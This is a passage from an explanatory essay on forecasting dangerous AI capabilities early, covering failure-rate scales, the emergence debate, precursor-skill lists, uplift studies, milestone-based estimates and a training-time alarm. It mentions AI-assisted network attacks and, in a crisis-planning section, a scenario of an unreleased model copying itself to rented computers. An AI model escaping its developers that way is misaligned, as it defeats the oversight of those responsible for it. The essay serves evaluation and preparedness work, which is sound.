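If a safeguard takes seven months to build, the warning has to come while AI still fails almost every attempt at the complete task. At that stage, evaluators have only partial results from which to estimate how far away the complete capability is. Several measurements could make that estimate more reliable, though each misses something different.

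### Six models on four scales

Suppose a company releases a new model every four months, and each model fails at any given step half as often as the previous model. A job has 100 such steps, and a single failure ruins the job.

| Model | One step succeeds | Gain over the previous model | Halvings of the failure rate | 100-step job succeeds | Job succeeds more often than not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
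| 1 | 92% | – | 0 | 0.02% | No |
| 2 | 96% | 4 points | 1 | 2% | No |
| 3 | 98% | 2 points | 2 | 13% | No |
| 4 | 99% | 1 point | 3 | 37% | No |
| 5 | 99.5% | 0.5 points | 4 | 61% | Yes |
| 6 | 99.75% | 0.25 points | 5 | 78% | Yes |

The shrinking gains produce the illusion of diminishing returns described earlier. The share of completed jobs follows an S-curve, and the last column jumps from no to yes. Only the number of halvings rises in a straight line, which makes it the easiest to extrapolate. The job succeeds half the time when each step fails about 0.7% of the time. A forecaster who had seen the first three models could have predicted eight months ahead that the fifth would reach that point.

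The blog post *more on progress in image recognition* (2017) treats the negative logarithm of the error rate as a better measure of progress than accuracy, because accuracy has to flatten as it approaches 100%. Its author had previously written that progress in image recognition was slowing down, based on shrinking gains in accuracy.

The logarithmic scale also magnifies measurement error. If a model fails once in 200 trials, its true failure rate could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 2.8%. That range covers nearly eight halvings, or more than two and a half years of progress at four months per halving. Ten failures in 4,000 trials narrow the range to about two halvings, which is still eight months. Mistakes in the test also matter more on this scale. If 1% of the questions have a wrong answer key, the measured failure rate levels off near 1% however good the models become.

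An average can hide a single weak step, as an earlier example showed. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) adds that a mean pass rate doesn't show how precise it is. Tests should also include steps from the whole length of a job. When Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total without reasoning at length, all but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best had made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Testing only the first step would have shown almost no difference between these models.

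### Were sudden abilities an effect of the metric?

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a similar argument about measurement scales from 2022 and 2023. Wei and colleagues reported "emergent" abilities, which small models lack but which appear suddenly once models pass a certain size or amount of training computation. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the metric might create the suddenness. If a model scores only when its whole answer matches exactly, its score can jump while the probability it gives to each correct word or symbol rises smoothly.

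*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a minimal version of the mechanism. Let a model's underlying score *z* rise slowly with its scale *s*:

*z* = *a* × log *s* + *b*.

If the benchmark records a pass whenever *z* exceeds a threshold τ, the result switches from 0 to 1 at one scale, although nothing unusual happens to *z* there.

Tasks with several steps can produce the same effect. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) compared 19 models on a reasoning benchmark. Models trained with less than about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations scored near zero, and scores rose sharply above that level. The paper suggests that errors accumulating over the steps caused this pattern, since one set of questions ended in a simple division, which hardly counts as an emergent ability. It also hypothesizes that splitting the tasks further would reveal a steady trend.

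Later work found jumps that a smoother metric doesn't remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured performance on two multiple-choice exams by the share of correct answers, the probability that the model gave to the correct option, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the predicted probabilities. All three measures stayed flat until the model's general error at predicting text fell below a certain level, and then improved. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), lists other tasks with jumps under continuous metrics, including modular arithmetic and some kinds of translation. It also questions how Schaeffer and colleagues counted emergence, because four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below their cut-off despite the obvious jump.

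Chance in training also matters. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models that were trained on addition and differed only in their random seeds. The models fell into two clusters even on a continuous measure, the error on the worst single symbol. An average over such models could rise smoothly while each model either had the ability or lacked it.

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps in capability, but not all. Evaluators should therefore use continuous measures wherever they can, since these will remove some surprises with little extra effort, but a curve that has been smooth so far can still jump.

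### Listing the skills that a threat requires

A forecaster also has to know which failure rates to watch. In *Precursory Capabilities* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception and related risks, proposes listing the skills without which a harmful action would be impossible. It calls these "but for" skills and arranges them on a scale from basic abilities to ones close to an unacceptable risk. Developers would tell government AI safety institutes as soon as they found one of these skills in a model, before releasing it, and the institutes would alert one another. Finding a skill could also trigger specific company safeguards, long before a model could do the whole harmful task.

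Since a chain can do no better than its weakest step, that step's success rate is the number to watch. Most threats have more than one possible chain, though. Suppose an attacker can get into a network by exploiting a software flaw, which AI manages 5% of the time, or by tricking an employee, which it manages 60% of the time. After either, the attacker has to spread through the network, which AI manages 80% of the time. The first route can't succeed more than 5% of the time, while the limit for the second is 60%. The number to report for the threat is the higher limit:

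ceiling = the maximum, over all routes, of the lowest success rate on that route.

Evaluators who listed only the first route would report a ceiling of 5%. The method fails this way whenever a listed skill isn't necessary, and evaluators can't be sure they have thought of every route.

AI may also score zero on its weakest step for years, which leaves forecasters no trend to extend. Evaluators can then test easier versions of that step. Gekker and colleagues recommend including tests below the danger threshold for this reason. They also recommend varying the setting of the tests, in case AI improves much faster in one setting than in others. In hacking, tests like these could have given about a year's notice, but they give none if a single improvement makes AI capable of every step at once.

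### Testing people together with AI

A list of AI's skills misses the cases in which a person supplies the skill that AI is weakest at. Evaluators can detect these cases by giving one group of people access to an AI system, withholding it from another, and comparing how well the two groups do. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), an earlier edition of the research priorities mentioned at the start, calls such comparisons "uplift studies".

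The result depends on who takes part. In the invented ten-step project described earlier, a person skilled at the hardest step succeeded 0.002% of the time alone and 35% of the time with AI. Testing twenty such people in each group would usually reveal the difference. The evaluators would miss the danger if they recruited novices who couldn't do the hardest step, because nearly everyone in both groups would fail.

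Detecting smaller effects takes many more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 5% to 15%, a study needs about 140 people in each group. A trial with 153 people split evenly, the size of the laboratory trial in biology mentioned earlier, would detect such a rise only about half the time. Studies of this size also take months. If one takes six months from start to publication, the time horizon of the best models will have grown about 2.6-fold by then, at the recent rate METR measured. Uplift studies can find dangers years before tests of AI alone would, but by the time the results are published, better models have replaced the ones tested. Participants also can't carry out a real attack, so they work on a harmless substitute.

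Measuring how much help an AI needs takes fewer resources. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind had an AI propose several next actions, ordered from most to least probable, and an expert chose the first useful one. If the expert chose option number *i*, the researchers estimated the probability that the AI would complete that step without help as 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)). *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) found that the resulting estimates were much too low and hardly related to how often the AI succeeded. This is partly because the formula gives each step a probability of only 1/2 even if the expert always chooses the first option, so a ten-step task gets an estimate of about one in a thousand when the AI might succeed every time.

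Gekker and colleagues consider a pass-or-fail score suitable for testing threats in which AI acts alone, but they consider the average success rate over subtasks more useful when the concern is that AI will help a person cause harm.

### From partial progress to a complete run

Evaluators can estimate how often an AI will complete a task it rarely completes by dividing the task into milestones, starting the AI at each one with the earlier work already done, and multiplying the success rates. Højmark and colleagues tested this on ten tasks, with 100 complete runs of each task and 100 trials per milestone. When a complete run counted as a success only if the AI passed every milestone in order, the estimates were accurate for nine tasks. When only the final answer counted, as it usually does in reality, the true success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval for seven tasks.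 The AI systems had found ways to the answer that skipped or reordered the milestones, so the estimates were consistently too low, which is the more dangerous direction of error for a safety test.

Evaluators also need to know how much progress an attacker loses after failing at a milestone. Suppose a task has four milestones, AI passes each one 5% of the time, and an attacker has 100 tries, each at a single milestone. The chance of finishing is about 0.06% if every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, but 74% if the attacker keeps all progress. A hacker who already controls one machine can often keep trying to reach the next, so many attacks on weakly defended networks are closer to the second case.

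In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate what can be concluded from a published result in which two Gemini models each failed all ten trials at each of four milestones. If failures erase all progress, such a record shows with 97.5% confidence that a model has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 185 tries. If failures erase no progress, the same limit holds for only 10 tries. Both results assume that the prepared starting points resemble situations the AI would reach on its own, that there is no other route to completing the task, and that tries don't succeed or fail together for a shared reason. The model in the example above, which has a 74% chance of finishing if it keeps its progress, would fail all forty trials about one time in eight.

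In hacking, projecting the average number of completed steps over time gave about two months' notice of the first full attack. Evaluators can also project this average over the computing budget. Suppose an AI completes an average of 10 steps of a 32-step attack with 10 million tokens, 13 with 30 million, and 16 with 90 million. Each tripling of the budget adds three steps, so the average would reach 32 at about 32 billion tokens. At $85 per 100 million tokens, the price of a run with Opus 4.6, that would cost about $27,000, and the first complete success would cost less. A company can use this estimate to judge which attackers could already afford the attack with the current model. The estimate fails if the curve levels off, as Sonnet 4.5's did in the AI Security Institute's tests.

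### An alarm inside the training run

All these methods test a model from outside. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, looked for a warning sign inside the model during training. The paper studied induction, which means noticing that a sequence appeared earlier in the text and continuing it the same way. Earlier research had found that before models learn induction, they develop a component that attends to the previous word or symbol. Howe tested whether the appearance of this component predicts when induction will follow.

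Howe trained 30 very small language models with identical settings but different random seeds. Induction appeared between 5,650 and 7,400 steps into training, where a step is one update of the model's internal numbers. The alarm was set to go off when the component's score reached 0.10, which happened a median of 975 steps before induction, or about 15% of the training up to that point. An alarm based on the model's overall prediction error ranked the 30 models equally well but went off only 50 steps before induction, so it mostly detected the change as it happened.

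To measure false alarms, Howe also trained 15 models that could not learn induction, either because their training text contained no repetition or because they had too few layers. The alarm did not go off for any of them. Howe then designed an artificial language in which the early component is useful for reasons other than induction, and there the alarm failed completely.

| Alarm | Training text | Median lead | False alarms when induction couldn't form |
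|---|---|---|---|
| Early component | Simple language | 975 steps | 0 of 10 |
| Early component | Trap language | – | 10 of 10 |
| Early component plus first signs of copying | Trap language | 1,900 steps | 0 of 10 |

The combined alarm gave no false alarms in the project's 33 blocked models, but that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%. A company that monitored 40 capabilities, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would get an average of two false alarms per training run.

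Howe fixed the forecasting rule before testing it on new settings. Its predicted intervals contained the true time for all ten models in one test and nine of ten in another. But the fixed lead of 975 steps didn't hold in every setting. Halving the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, made the lead 2.3 times as long. A proportional rule, which puts induction at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm sounded, worked better and was right for all five models in a further test.

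If the same proportion held in a large training run, a capability that appeared on day 60 would set off the alarm around day 50. Ten days would be enough to pause the run but not to build a safeguard that takes seven months. In seven public series of larger models, the early component appeared before induction, but the developers had saved too few versions to measure the gap well.

The step from induction to, say, designing a pathogen is much greater. Nobody knows which internal component comes before most dangerous capabilities. A company also trains its largest model only once, so it doesn't have 30 copies for calibrating an alarm or blocked versions for counting false alarms. Howe lists these obstacles and doesn't claim that the method works for the most advanced models. An attempt to build an alarm without a known component seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning in experiments on another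 kind of sudden learning, but it raised false alarms in a confirmation test. An alarm during training also can't detect abilities that a finished model gains later from better tools.

### Preparing without a date

Since every measurement can miss something, some researchers would rely less on prediction. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) notes that many approaches to AI risk focus on finding harmful capabilities and controlling how developers build and release AI systems, and it argues for also helping society adapt. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence and want to make it central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think neither aligning models nor restricting access to them will be enough.

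Tested backups help a hospital whichever model attacks it and whenever the attack comes, and they also help against human hackers and broken disks. This argument for resilience is strong where recovery is possible, but weaker for a pandemic, where people die before the response is complete. A resilience programme can also be too slow, as easily as any other safeguard. Kapoor and colleagues also plan regular tests of whether AI can do open-ended research, partly to get early warning of AI that improves itself.

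*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governments start planning from the response to a crisis. A planner imagines, for example, that an unreleased model has copied itself to rented computers, and asks who would notice, which agency would be in charge, and what legal power it would need to shut the computers down. Answering these questions doesn't require estimating how likely the scenario is. The paper points to the UK, where an influenza pandemic topped the government's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The preparations for it didn't allow for a disease being spread by people without symptoms, as COVID-19 was.

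Their method covers biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and concentration of power. For each threat, they choose scenarios that differ as much as possible, then rate whether each government response would help, whether it would be available in time without preparation, and whether anything could replace it. In a pilot, they rated 13 of 65 responses and judged that most wouldn't be available in time unless the government had prepared them. The ability to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most strategies. The researchers did the ratings themselves, with at most two per response, so the ranking is only illustrative.

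The pilot also suggests that the defence can have bottlenecks. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 responses, with no substitutes. If each had an independent 90% chance of working, all 12 would work only 28% of the time. A government that prepares only 11 of them may gain very little.

No government can afford to prepare for everything, so it has to decide what comes first. *The Singapore Consensus* describes setting such priorities as one of the main uses of risk assessment. It also describes the dilemma that early measures may prove unnecessary, while waiting for clear evidence may leave society unprepared. Mengesha and colleagues accept that planners can add predictions by giving some scenarios more weight. Planners who leave out the weights still rely on some prediction, because they treat every scenario on the list as equally important, and someone had to choose the list.

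However, the forecast needed for this can be much rougher than one used to set an alarm. Suppose a government can afford one of two measures. The first helps in 20 of 32 scenarios and the second in 8 others, and every scenario would do the same damage. If all the scenarios are equally likely, the first measure is better. The second becomes better once the government thinks its eight scenarios have a combined probability above about 45%, assuming the other 24 are equally likely. Officials who put that probability at 60% would therefore choose the same measure as officials who put it at 90%.

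Timing matters more for preparations that wear out. Medicines expire, trained staff leave, and an emergency plan written for one generation of AI may not fit the next. A government that makes these preparations ten years early has to keep paying to renew them, while a law or a secure laboratory is more likely to last.
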